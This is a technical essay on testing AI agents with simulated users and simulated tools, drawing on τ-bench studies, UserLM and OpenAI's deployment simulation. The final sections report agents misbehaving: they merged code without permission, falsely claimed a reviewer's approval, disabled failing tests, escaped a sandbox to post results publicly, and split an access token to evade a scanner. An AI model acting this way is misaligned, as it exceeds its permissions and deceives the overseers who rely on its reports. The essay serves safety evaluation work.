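A simulated user starts with a goal, often with fallbacks in case it proves impossible. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from online retail. A customer has placed an order for more than $1,160 but has only $1,131 left on the card, and wants to split the payment between two cards. If the shop doesn't allow that, the customer would cancel the most expensive item. If that isn't possible either, the customer would switch everything to cheaper versions, or as a last resort cancel the order.

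The card balance and the fallbacks are private facts that the simulator can see but the assistant can't. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) point out in *SimulatorArena* that an assistant with all the information could finish the task without any conversation. A persona adds the user's background, knowledge and habits, such as writing in fragments or losing patience quickly.

The developer must also decide how much detail to put in the goal. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, found that a simulator with no goal can't be steered towards a task, while one with a fully detailed goal mostly repeats it. They chose to give the simulator a short statement of what the user wants overall and let it choose the words and the order.

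Finally, the simulator needs rules for revealing facts and for stopping. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) describes the rules in τ-bench, a widely used benchmark for customer-service agents. The simulated customer is instructed to reveal information gradually and invent nothing, and it writes a stop marker only once it has achieved its goal. Because this customer can't give up, developers need a different stopping rule to test how an agent treats people who are about to leave.

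### Prompted assistants and trained user models

The easiest way to make a simulated user is to tell an ordinary assistant model to play one. But developers train assistants to be clear, thorough and agreeable, and they remain so when playing a user.

Naous and colleagues instead trained a model, UserLM-8B, on the user's side of 343,951 English conversations from WildChat. GPT-4o first summarised each user's goal without the details. UserLM-8B then learned to predict each user message from that goal and the conversation so far, and to predict an end marker where the real user had stopped. The team started from a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to act as an assistant, because this worked better than starting from a chat model.

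| | GPT-4o, prompted | UserLM-8B | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words across opening messages | 74% | 95% | 94% |
| AI detector's average score for "written by a person" | 3% | 80% | 90% |
| Stays in the user's role when the assistant asks it for the answer | 39% | 94% | |
| Keeps to its request when the assistant suggests something else | 71% | 95% | |
| Accuracy in predicting where the real user stopped (F1) | 1% | 64% | |

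Naous and colleagues had GPT-4o act as the assistant on 65 maths and programming tasks. The assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8B did. They consider the lower score the more realistic estimate.

But part of the drop may come from the simulator itself. UserLM-8B conveyed only about 76% of the information in its goal, while GPT-4o conveyed about 85%. It also added extra requirements, such as a particular name for a function, much more often (44% against 1%). An assistant can't meet a requirement that the user never mentions, and a program with a new function name may fail a test written for the old one. Naous and colleagues didn't give the same 65 tasks to people, so nobody knows which score is closer to what real users would get.

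### Making a population of users

A test set needs many different users, because people get different results from the same assistant. Dou and colleagues paid 107 people to work on maths problems or documents with nine models. In 35% of the cases where two people worked on the same maths problem with the same model, only one reached the right answer.

To reproduce this variety, Dou and colleagues built a profile of each person from their real conversation, using GPT-4o to extract what the person knew or preferred and how they wrote. To choose which habits to record, the team showed GPT-4o real conversations beside simulated ones and asked what distinguished them. They cut the resulting list of more than 60 attributes to just under 30 for each task, including message length, grammar and how the person gave feedback. Profiles of real individuals keep the natural combinations of traits, which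 a developer would lose by picking each trait at random. But a detailed profile can identify someone, so it needs the same protection as the conversation it came from.

To match the population to real use, a developer can draw goals from usage clusters in proportion to their share of traffic. Personas are harder because developers often know how common each trait is but not how the traits combine. Suppose that of 100 users, 20 are new and write in their first language, 10 are experienced and write in a second language, 20 are new and write in a second language, and 50 have neither trait. Overall, 40% are new and 30% write in a second language. If the developer assigned the traits independently at those rates, about 12% of simulated users would have both, compared with 20% of real users.

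Survey statisticians handle this by raking. They adjust the profile weights until the first trait matches its known total, then do the same for the second. The second adjustment shifts the first total, so they repeat the process until both match. In this example, about 35% of the weighted population would have both traits instead of 25%. Raking preserves the traits' tendency to occur together, but it can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded.

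The developer also has to check that the simulators behave as their personas require. Dou and colleagues found that simulators followed instructions about interaction style less reliably as the profile grew longer. If 30% of real messages are three words or shorter and only 5% of simulated ones are, the simulated users don't match the real ones, even if the right share of personas includes the word "terse".

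### The τ-bench loop

A τ-bench task contains an instruction for the simulated customer, a database and a set of company policies. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The customer writes a message, and the agent replies or uses tools to read and change the database. The tools run on a small but real database, so no language model has to invent their results. When the conversation ends, a program passes the agent only if the database matches the expected final state and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed.

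In 2026, two teams replaced the simulated customer with people and left the rest of the loop in place.

### Thirty-one simulators against 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in the United States, recruited to play the customers across all 165 tasks. The study collected three separate batches of human conversations, so three people attempted each task. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout.

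Zhou and colleagues summarise the comparison in the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100. Four of them concern behaviour: communication style, how the user gives information, how the user asks and answers questions, and reactions to errors. Each behaviour score averages several measures, such as the share of turns with polite wording, and each measure is scored as

200 × smaller value ÷ (simulated value + human value)

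People used polite wording in 15.3% of turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%, so GPT-4o scores 48 on that measure. The fifth score compares the agent's success rates with simulated and human users on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth compares the ratings that people and language models give the agent afterwards.

| | One batch of people against the others | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
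| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Questions and clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
| Reactions to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 models at imitating users. More capable models were not reliably better at this. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, below the much smaller and older Claude 3 Haiku at 61.8. Newer GPT models, however, tended to score higher than older ones.

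The behaviour of GPT-4o shows where the differences lie:

| Share of user turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wanted to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the person playing the customer typed only those, and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, replied in polite full sentences, explained that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns.

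The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the test too easy by volunteering information, tolerating mistakes and rarely showing frustration.

The participants' role-playing may also explain part of the gap. A participant who misreads the instruction sheet can ask for the wrong exchange and cause a failure that a model following the instructions closely would avoid. Real customers make mistakes too, but they know what they want. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by using a language model to filter out conversations with poor role-playing.

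The success figures also depend on the automatic check, so 63.6% and 77.8% don't measure the share of customers who got what they wanted. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the check marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. The comparison between people and simulators is still valid because the same check scored both sets of conversations.

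### Results by dialect, age and country

Seshadri and colleagues first changed only the model playing the customer and kept GPT-4o as the agent. On the 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who upgraded the simulator between two releases could mistake such a difference for an improvement in the agent. Seshadri and colleagues can't tell whether the rate was higher because Sonnet 4.5 is a more helpful customer or because it saw τ-bench tasks in training.

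They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks from a set of 18. They had chosen the set by running τ-bench five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then picking three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. The agent's average success rate with simulated customers on these tasks was therefore 50%.

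Their calibration error measures how far the simulated results are from the human ones at each of these difficulty levels:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human conversations at that level) × |success rate with people − success rate with simulated users|

| Participants in the United States | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
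| Speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) | 39.4% | 20.3 |

For speakers of Standard American English, the simulation's estimate of the agent's success rate was almost exactly right on average, because errors at different difficulty levels cancelled out. For AAVE speakers, the estimate was more than ten percentage points too high. The gap in the agent's success rate between the two dialects was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for AAVE speakers. With AAVE speakers, the agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item.

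The difference between dialects remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Since they recruited only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of AAVE, the study can't separate the effect of dialect from the effects of other differences between the groups. Success rates among younger participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries could be due to chance.

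Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulators understate success on the hardest tasks. The agent never succeeded on these tasks with simulated customers, but succeeded 30.8% of the time with Americans. This finding is weaker than it looks because the team selected these tasks for having failed in all five simulated runs, so the human result could only be equal or higher. An agent that completes a task a quarter of the time has about a 24% chance of failing it five times in a row, so some of the "0%" results were probably due to chance. Even with a perfect simulator, selecting tasks by simulated success would make simulated success look too low on the hardest tasks and too high on the easiest. This effect doesn't explain the gap between dialects, since the selection was the same for both groups.

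### How the two studies fit together

Both studies found that simulated customers were far too polite and that the choice of simulator changes the agent's score. Simulators also overstated success on average, by up to 14 points in the study by Zhou and colleagues and by about five among the Americans in the study by Seshadri and colleagues. The two studies' success rates aren't comparable, because Seshadri and colleagues used an older agent and a deliberately balanced set of tasks.

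Zhou and colleagues found simulators too wordy, but Seshadri and colleagues found that GPT-4o and people wrote about the same number of words per turn. Seshadri and colleagues had removed descriptions of the customer's personality from the instructions, which may have contributed to the difference.

The two studies also give different impressions of calibration. Zhou and colleagues measured an error of 9.6 for GPT-4o, barely more than the 8.1 they found when comparing one batch of people with the others. Seshadri and colleagues report 15.1 for American participants but give no figure for people compared with people, so it is unclear how much of their error is ordinary variation. Zhou and colleagues also set difficulty by averaging over all the simulators, which makes that measure less sensitive to a few unlucky runs. But they don't break down their results by dialect, so their small overall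 error could hide a large one for a minority of users.

A safety tester should also look at who caused the failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent was solely responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24.5% of those with people. Most failures with people began with a user's mistake, such as misunderstanding a question or leaving out part of the request. A simulated test set would contain few examples of how an agent behaves after such a mistake, including whether it notices the mistake before changing an order.

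### Whether better prompts help

An obvious remedy is to tell the simulator about its faults. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. They tried it on 50 tasks:

| | People | Standard prompt | Persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with polite wording | 11% | 44% | 28% |
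| Share of the user's words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Turns expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns containing a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | | 18 | 29 |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt made the simulator less polite and slower to give information, but it also made it express too much uncertainty. Nearly four of the 6.3 points lost on the index come from reactions to errors. That score depends on rare behaviours, so small changes can move it a lot. For instance, emotional language matched the human rate of 1.3% of turns before the prompt and fell to 0.7% with it, which lowered that measure from 100 to 70. The prompt may therefore have done less harm than the drop in the index implies, but calibration error also rose, so it is no evidence that the prompt helped.

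Seshadri and colleagues tried a simpler instruction, telling the simulator to use polite phrases at most once or twice. The calibration error fell by 4.9 for AAVE speakers and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer a typical name and a city from a particular country improved the match for India by 7.9 and worsened it for Kenya by 8.6. There were only 18 tasks, so some of these changes are probably noise, but the results suggest that developers should test a persona prompt separately for each group it is supposed to represent.

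Dou and colleagues report much better results from detailed profiles. They had people and a language model rate the assistants, then compared the two sets of ratings across 27 combinations of model and task type. Adding profiles to a simulator raised the rank correlation between the ratings from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing documents. The simulation cost less than 3% as much as using people.

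However, each profile came from the same conversation that the simulator was meant to reproduce. A profile that describes someone as struggling with a concept may partly reflect how badly the assistant explained it. The correlations therefore show how well a simulator can imitate a known person, and may be too optimistic for new users. They also measure only whether the simulator ranks assistants correctly, which it can do while overstating every assistant's success.

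### Why trained user models did badly on τ-bench

UserLM-8B looked much more human than prompted assistants in its developers' tests, but it scored only 62.0 on the User-Sim Index. The other specialised models also scored below the best general ones. A released version of HumanLM scored lowest, at 46.9. HumanLM was trained to match a user's stance and emotions as well as the wording (Wu, Choi and colleagues, *HumanLM*, 2026). The released version specialises in opinions, so customer service was very different from its training.

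Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement over UserLM-8B. Naous and colleagues mostly tested whether it sounded and behaved like a person in open-ended chats similar to its training data, whereas a τ-bench customer has to keep track of order numbers, addresses and several conditions. UserLM-8B included nearly twice as many identifiers per turn as people did, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. The agent succeeded less often with all the specialised models than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to poor instruction-following, so a low agent success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic.

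In October 2026, Gul, Laban and colleagues released UserLM-2.0, the latest attempt to combine the two strengths, described in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*. They first trained a model on WildChat, as before, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for covering the goal and for evading detection by a second model trained to recognise simulated users. When they kept the second model fixed, the simulator soon learned to evade it by writing longer messages over fewer turns, so they retrained the second model every 25 steps.

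Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if it covers at least 80% of the user's goal, ends properly, avoids basic faults such as copying out the goal, and passes a naturalness test, in which at least one of three detectors must classify the user's side as human-written. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier user model. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer assistant prompted to act as a user, passed the naturalness test in only 10.2% of conversations.

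More than half of UserLM-2.0's conversations are still invalid, and discarding them could distort the test set. If long, complicated requests fail the validity check most often, the remaining conversations will be too simple. Two of the three detectors are also closely related to the one used in training. Gul and colleagues measure naturalness and coverage, which are useful, but comparing agents' success with UserLM-2.0 and with people on the same tasks would better show whether the simulator is suitable for measuring failure rates.

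### Users who can walk away

People playing a role have no stake in the outcome, so a simulator that matches them perfectly may still not match real customers. Chen tested simulators on 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, of which 793 ended in a verified payment. The method resembles replay, except that the model writes the customer's next message instead of the agent's. The simulator received the customer's profile and a real conversation up to the customer's turn, then wrote the next message. A language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

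Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. Simulated customers were also nearly twice as likely to be weighing up the offer (40.1% against 21.9%). The simulator was close to reality for customers who did buy. Telling the simulator it could be bored, impatient or unresponsive reduced its average bias to about a fifth. But it still made non-buyers too keen relative to buyers, and Chen concludes that better prompts won't solve the problem.

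That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would show some of this gap. Suppose that after a certain sales pitch, half of customers lose interest and half continue. Without information about who will eventually buy, a perfect simulator would simulate a loss of interest with 50% probability in every such conversation. Its simulated customers would therefore seem too interested compared with the real customers who left, and not interested enough compared with those who stayed. The average bias is better evidence of a fault in the simulator, and the new prompt removed most of that bias.

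In safety tests, simulated users resist the agent too little. An agent that pressures people who say "not now" might rarely do so in a test where simulated customers ask about the price instead.

### Simulating malicious users

Developers also simulate people who try to misuse a model. An assistant model prompted to play this role may refuse or be too polite, and most models trained to simulate users have few examples of misuse in their training data. Gul and colleagues, for example, trained UserLM-2.0 only on WildChat conversations labelled non-toxic. Adding the toxic ones wouldn't be enough, because toxicity isn't the same as misuse, and a polite request for help with fraud contains no abusive language.

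A simulator can learn from logs of misuse how people word harmful requests, what excuses they offer, how they react to a refusal and how long they persist. In the earlier red-teaming example, an attacker who made a hundred attempts got through about 63% of the time. If 90% of malicious users stop after three attempts and the rest make a hundred, only about 9% of all malicious users succeed. A simulator that always makes a hundred attempts would therefore greatly overstate how often real misuse succeeds.

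The logs are a biased sample, however, because developers mostly label the misuse that their filters catch. If there were 900 clumsy attackers and 100 skilled ones, and a filter caught 80% of the first group and 10% of the second, the labelled logs would contain 720 clumsy attackers and 10 skilled ones. The skilled share would fall from 10% to 1.4%, and a simulator trained on these logs would mostly imitate attackers the filter already catches. Bans also cut some attacks short, which makes attackers look less persistent than they are.

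Logs don't reliably show what users intended, so a simulator trained on them learns only how users word their messages. Logs also record how attackers responded to an earlier model's refusals, but attackers will change their methods as models and defences change.

It makes sense to keep simulated malicious users separate from ordinary ones and report a failure rate for each. A developer can combine the two rates using an estimate of how much traffic is malicious, and show how the combined rate changes if that estimate is too low.

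### Checking a simulator on a small human sample

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases.

1. Decide what the simulator is for, and set limits for acceptable error before seeing any results. Ranking two agents requires less accuracy than estimating a failure rate.
2. Choose tasks from every domain and difficulty level. Use one set of simulated runs to judge difficulty and a fresh set for the comparison, so that lucky and unlucky runs don't distort the result.
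3. Recruit people who resemble the product's users, including the groups most likely to get worse results. Where possible, let them bring their own problems. Dou and colleagues let participants choose a maths problem or writing topic because randomly assigned ones led to shallow conversations.
4. Divide the participants into two groups. Use the first group's conversations to improve the simulator and the second group's to test it. Comparing the groups with each other also shows how much people vary.
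5. Run people and simulators with the same agents, including one that is known to be worse. A simulator that is equally satisfied with both agents is too forgiving.
6. Give the simulator some of the real conversations up to a user's turn, as Chen did, and compare its next message with the real one. This shows whether the simulator reacts differently in the same situation, before the conversations have had time to diverge.
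7. Compare message length, politeness, the pace of information, the point at which users stop, and the agent's success rate, overall and for each group. Read a sample of failures from both sides and record whether the agent or the user caused them.
8. Run the simulator several times, then try a second model in its place. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (a 2026 paper on testing business agents) requires a simulator to express every part of the user's request, add nothing new, and give stable results when the agent hasn't changed.

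If a language model does some of the comparing, people need to check its judgements too. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) describes a blind test in which people chose the more faithful of two simulated conversations. The automatic judge agreed with them 80.5% of the time when its scores for the two conversations differed by one point, and 97.4% of the time when the scores differed by at least three. The test left out ties, so close cases are less certain than these figures suggest. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), which simulates customers receiving business calls, reports human checks of 500 samples for each measure, with substantial agreement.

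Researchers can also use the human sample to correct the simulated result. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of 1,000 simulated tasks. People also play the user on 150 of those tasks, and on these the agent succeeds 77% of the time with the simulator and 64% with people. Subtracting the 13-point gap from 75% gives a corrected estimate of 62%. With 150 conversations, the 64% figure alone is uncertain by about eight points either way, and by more if each person contributes several.

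This correction works only for fairly common outcomes. A sample of 150 conversations can show whether the simulated users behave like people, but checking a rate as low as model A's in the e-mail example requires production traffic.

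## Simulating tools and environments for agents

The agents in the τ-bench studies worked with a small database that a test program could copy and reset, but a coding agent at a company works with thousands of files, a build server, a ticket system and colleagues' unfinished changes. To test a candidate model on that work before release, a developer has to supply that environment or a convincing simulation of it.

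### Why agent runs are harder to replay than chats

A chat prefix contains nearly everything the old model had when it replied, but an agent's log doesn't preserve the files, services and running programs behind its tool results. Williams and colleagues note that a typical agent run can involve hundreds of tool calls that depend on or change something outside the conversation.

The recorded results are useful only while the candidate makes the same calls as the old model. If the old model opened the billing code and the candidate searches for "discount" instead, the log has no result for that search. Even a candidate that matched the old model's next call 95% of the time would have about an 8% chance of following the log for 50 calls. Once the candidate has edited a file, even an identical command may need a different result. For example, rerunning the tests should show the effect of the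 candidate's edit rather than the old model's.

Live systems would return the right results, but the candidate could do damage during the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during tests that had internet access by mistake. An exact offline copy of everything would be safer, but Williams and colleagues consider this infeasible in many cases. The remaining option is to have a language model write the tool results.

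### The basic tool simulator

Williams and colleagues build on ToolEmu, which Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2024. ToolEmu tests agents for risky behaviour, using a language model to simulate the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where the test runs. When the agent writes a tool call, the testing software sends it to the model instead of the real tool, along with the history of the run, so no command is executed. The model writes a plausible result, the agent reads it, and the run continues.

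*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) gives a typical prompt for such a simulator. The simulator first checks that the call is readable, the tool exists and no required detail is missing. If an e-mail has no recipient, for example, it returns an error naming the missing field. If the call passes these checks, it writes specific, realistic output. The prompt also asks the simulator to score each call, which is useful for training an agent. A safety test should use a separate grader, because if the simulator also grades, one mistake about the state of the files could distort both the tool output and the grade.

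*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways simulators go wrong: they make up changes that the real tool would not have made, write results that contradict themselves, and lose track of earlier changes. In the third case, a file that an agent deleted at step 10 might appear in a directory listing at step 60.

To measure the errors in single steps, the team gave seven models the full state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's own code. Each model had to predict the tool's output and the new state. The seven models almost always got the state right when the call changed nothing, but did much worse when it changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2's results show the pattern:

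| Changes caused by the call | Output exactly right | New state exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

These figures probably understate how well simulators can perform. A single wrong value makes the whole state count as wrong, and the model may not receive enough information to work out some values, such as the current time. The models also ran without extended reasoning. But the gap between the output and state columns matters for safety tests. For calls with three to six changes, the output was usually right but the state was almost always wrong, so the agent would notice nothing until a later step depended on the state. Simulating from a log is harder still, because the simulator has to infer the current state from the history.

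Simulated tool results can also affect how a run is judged. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model judging whether agents had completed their tasks recognised 96.7% of successes when the results came from real tools and 91.3% when they came from simulated ones. That loss is tolerable for measuring success, which is common, but false alarms at a similar rate would outnumber real cases of a rare failure.

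### What OpenAI gives its simulator

Williams and colleagues gave the simulator four additional sources of information, so that it has to invent less.

A simulator with access to the original run can return the recorded result when the candidate makes the same call as the old model, and adapt that result when the call is similar. The original run also includes chance failures, such as a ten-minute service outage. Williams and colleagues consider this important because unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. The original run becomes less useful as the candidate's actions diverge from the old model's. It could also bias the comparison between models, since a simulator that adapts every result from the old run may steer the candidate towards the old model's actions.

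The second addition is a container, an isolated copy of a computer's working environment, holding the code as it stood at that moment. It includes untracked files, which are on the user's machine but not in the project's version history. The simulator can run the candidate's commands there and return the real output, as long as they don't need a network or other outside state. Results from the container are the most reliable, but it can't reproduce a customer database or a program running on another machine. OpenAI says deployment simulation takes one-time infrastructure work, after which developers can reuse prefixes and graders. For coding agents, some of the work recurs, because untracked files are lost unless somebody saves them at the time.

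A database of tool calls and results from other conversations gives the simulator examples of what a given tool usually returns. *MCP-Persona* (2026), which simulates personal applications with code, suggests how much such examples help. When its simulated tools drew on recorded behaviour as well as documentation, two measures of how closely their responses matched the real ones roughly tripled. With documentation alone, the tools returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes and formats. Examples from other conversations help the simulator get the format right, but they don't contain the facts of the current conversation, such as whether anyone approved a particular code review.

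Some simulators only look up stored results. The simulator in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (2026) stores an outcome for each expected combination of tool and arguments, and returns a fixed default for anything else. This keeps results consistent across tests. In a safety test, though, a candidate that took an unexpected route would get a series of default messages, and those routes are often the ones a tester wants to see.

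Finally, the simulator can consult read-only versions of network services to work out what a call would return. This supplies facts that no log contains, such as the text of a ticket the old model never read. However, the services show their current state, so if the recorded run took place in March and a colleague closed the ticket in April, the candidate will find it already closed. The services also don't contain anything the candidate has created during the test. If the candidate creates a ticket and then looks for it, the simulator has to add that ticket to the list the service returns. Read-only access also carries some risk, because a search request can send a password or a customer's name to an outside service.

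### The test on 120,000 coding runs

Williams and colleagues tested these additions on their sample of roughly 120,000 Codex runs by OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had carried out the original runs. The team had GPT-5.5 continue from the same prefixes while GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, received each prefix with one real and one simulated ending, in random order, and had to pick the real one.

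Without the additions, the discriminator picked the simulated ending as the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. Each addition the team tested seemed to help on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up.

The improvement is large, but the final figure depends on the discriminator used. Over eight rounds, OpenAI's agents alternately rewrote the simulator's prompt to win more often and the discriminator's prompt to make it harder to fool. The simulator may have become good at fooling this one discriminator, as UserLM-2.0 did when its detector stayed fixed, although here both sides kept improving. Using GPT-5.4 for both roles is a bigger concern. If GPT-5.4 is wrong about how a tool reports errors, the simulator will repeat the mistake and the discriminator may well accept it. A discriminator from another developer, or experienced programmers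 reading a few hundred pairs, would be a useful check.

The two endings also came from different models, so the score reflects both the realism of the tools and any difference in how GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 work. The sample included only runs with a complete record of the code, where the container helps most. The simulator would have to make up much more for a travel agent that depends on airline prices and hotel bookings.

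Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 continue prefixes from its own runs, and found misbehaviour rates similar to those in real internal use. This is more direct evidence for forecasting than the discriminator's score, because simulated endings can look as real as actual ones and still have a different failure rate.

Testers can also score simulated results one at a time. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) has a judge compare each simulated result with the real one on format, checkable facts, consistency with earlier steps and typical tool behaviour. The judge's prompt includes a reminder that the simulator couldn't see the real environment. This allowance is fair when comparing simulators, but a wrong result can distort a failure rate even if the simulator couldn't have avoided it.

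### One coding run, step by step

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports that, in real use, coding agents have merged changes without permission, falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, and disabled tests even after reasoning that they shouldn't. A developer may want to know how often a candidate model does these things.

In an invented run, a programmer at an online shop writes: "A checkout test is failing. Fix it and open a pull request for Dana, but don't merge it." A pull request is a proposed change that a colleague reviews before anyone merges it into the shared code. The candidate works as follows:

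| Step | Candidate's action | Source of the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runs the tests | Executed in the container | Two tests fail |
| 2 | Corrects a rounding error and runs the tests again | Executed in the container | One test still fails because it needs the payment service |
| 3 | Asks the payment service for its status | Looked up in the original run | No response, as in the old model's run |
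| 4 | Tries a backup server, which the old model never did | Invented, using the format of past results | Connection refused |
| 5 | Opens a pull request | Invented | Pull request 482 created |
| 6 | Checks whether Dana has approved it | Invented | Review pending |

The results in steps 1 and 2 are as trustworthy as the container. Step 3 reproduces a real outage. From step 4 on, the simulator's outputs can change the measured behaviour.

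Because the backup server refuses the connection, the candidate has a failing test that it can't fix. It can report the problem honestly or disable the test. If the server had answered, the test might have passed, and the candidate would have had no reason to disable it. Suppose the candidate disables the test in 20% of the cases where the server refuses and never when it answers. If the real server refuses one connection in ten, the true rate of disabling the test is 2%. A simulator that always invents a refusal would give a rate of 20%, and one that always invents a connection would give zero, although the candidate's tendencies are the same.

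Step 6 can hide a failure. If the simulator writes that Dana has approved the change, a candidate that would have falsely claimed her approval will now be making a true claim. Steps 5 and 6 also have to agree. If the simulator checks the real service at step 6, it will find no pull request 482, and the candidate might then open a duplicate or conclude that it is in a test.

If the candidate then tries to merge the change, the grader should count the attempt, whatever result the simulator returns. A simulated "permission denied" doesn't make the decision harmless, because the candidate made it before seeing the result.

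To limit the error from invented results, the developer can record the source of every result and rerun the test from step 4 with each plausible answer. In this example, the reruns would give a failure rate of 20% when the backup server refuses the connection and zero when it doesn't. If past calls show that the server refuses one connection in ten, weighting the two rates by those frequencies gives the correct 2%. Without such records, the developer can only report the range. Dropping every run that contains an invented result would be a mistake, because the remaining runs would mostly be those in which the candidate stayed close to the old model's path.

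### Adding the test at the end of a real run

Some situations are too rare to wait for in traffic. Live-Usage Replay Evaluations (LURE; Igor Ivanov, 2026) replay a realistic agent run and add the test request at the end. For example, the candidate might see forty steps of ordinary work on a website, then a request to switch off the log that records its actions. The long history gives the test an ordinary setting. It also already contains tool results, so the test needs a simulator only for what happens after the new request.

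Ivanov says he made these tests indistinguishable from production data. This is an informal description from the person who built them, so it is weaker evidence than a measured result such as the 49.5% above. The most likely weak point is the transition from the history to the new request. For example, a user who has spent an hour correcting button colours would need a reason to ask about logs.

In Ivanov's experience, chats are much easier to make realistic than agent runs, and text-only agent runs are easier than those that use the internet or a computer screen. It isn't clear how much realism affects the results. He reports that making one of his highly realistic benchmarks less realistic didn't change the model's behaviour, but that another paper found a change in a similar experiment.

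Because the tester chooses the final request, LURE can show how a model responds to a situation but not how often the situation arises.

### Why short tests miss failures in long runs

A test that ends too early is inadequate even if each step is realistic. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that an evaluation is most useful when it matches both the distribution and the length of real deployment runs. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, then paused access after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed.

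Length matters partly because more steps give more chances to fail. If the risk is the same at every step, a tester can measure it in short runs and calculate the rate for long ones. This doesn't work if the risk appears late. The table compares two invented agents:

| Length of run | Runs with a failure, if each step carries a 0.1% risk | Runs with a failure, if the same risk begins after step 200 |
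|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 2% | 0% |
| 200 steps | 18% | 0% |
| 500 steps | 39% | 26% |

Even a million 20-step runs would reveal nothing about the agent whose risk starts after step 200.

OpenAI suggests that risk might rise during a run partly because its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. A rule from the first message, such as "don't merge it", might have less influence hundreds of steps later. Training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned for longer.

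Tests can also miss behavior that depends on persistence. During a test on a public programming contest, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one and submitted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up. A test with a half-hour limit would have recorded no escape. A tool simulator might have missed the escape however long the test ran, because nobody knew about the weakness and a simulated sandbox contains only the weaknesses that the simulator generates.

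Some failures are visible only across several steps. In another case, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions when a scanner blocked it for using an access token (a digital key). The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them at runtime, so the scanner could not detect the whole token. OpenAI observes that each step can look acceptable even when nobody would have approved the sequence. A grader that labels actions one at a time could pass them all, so it has to evaluate the whole run.

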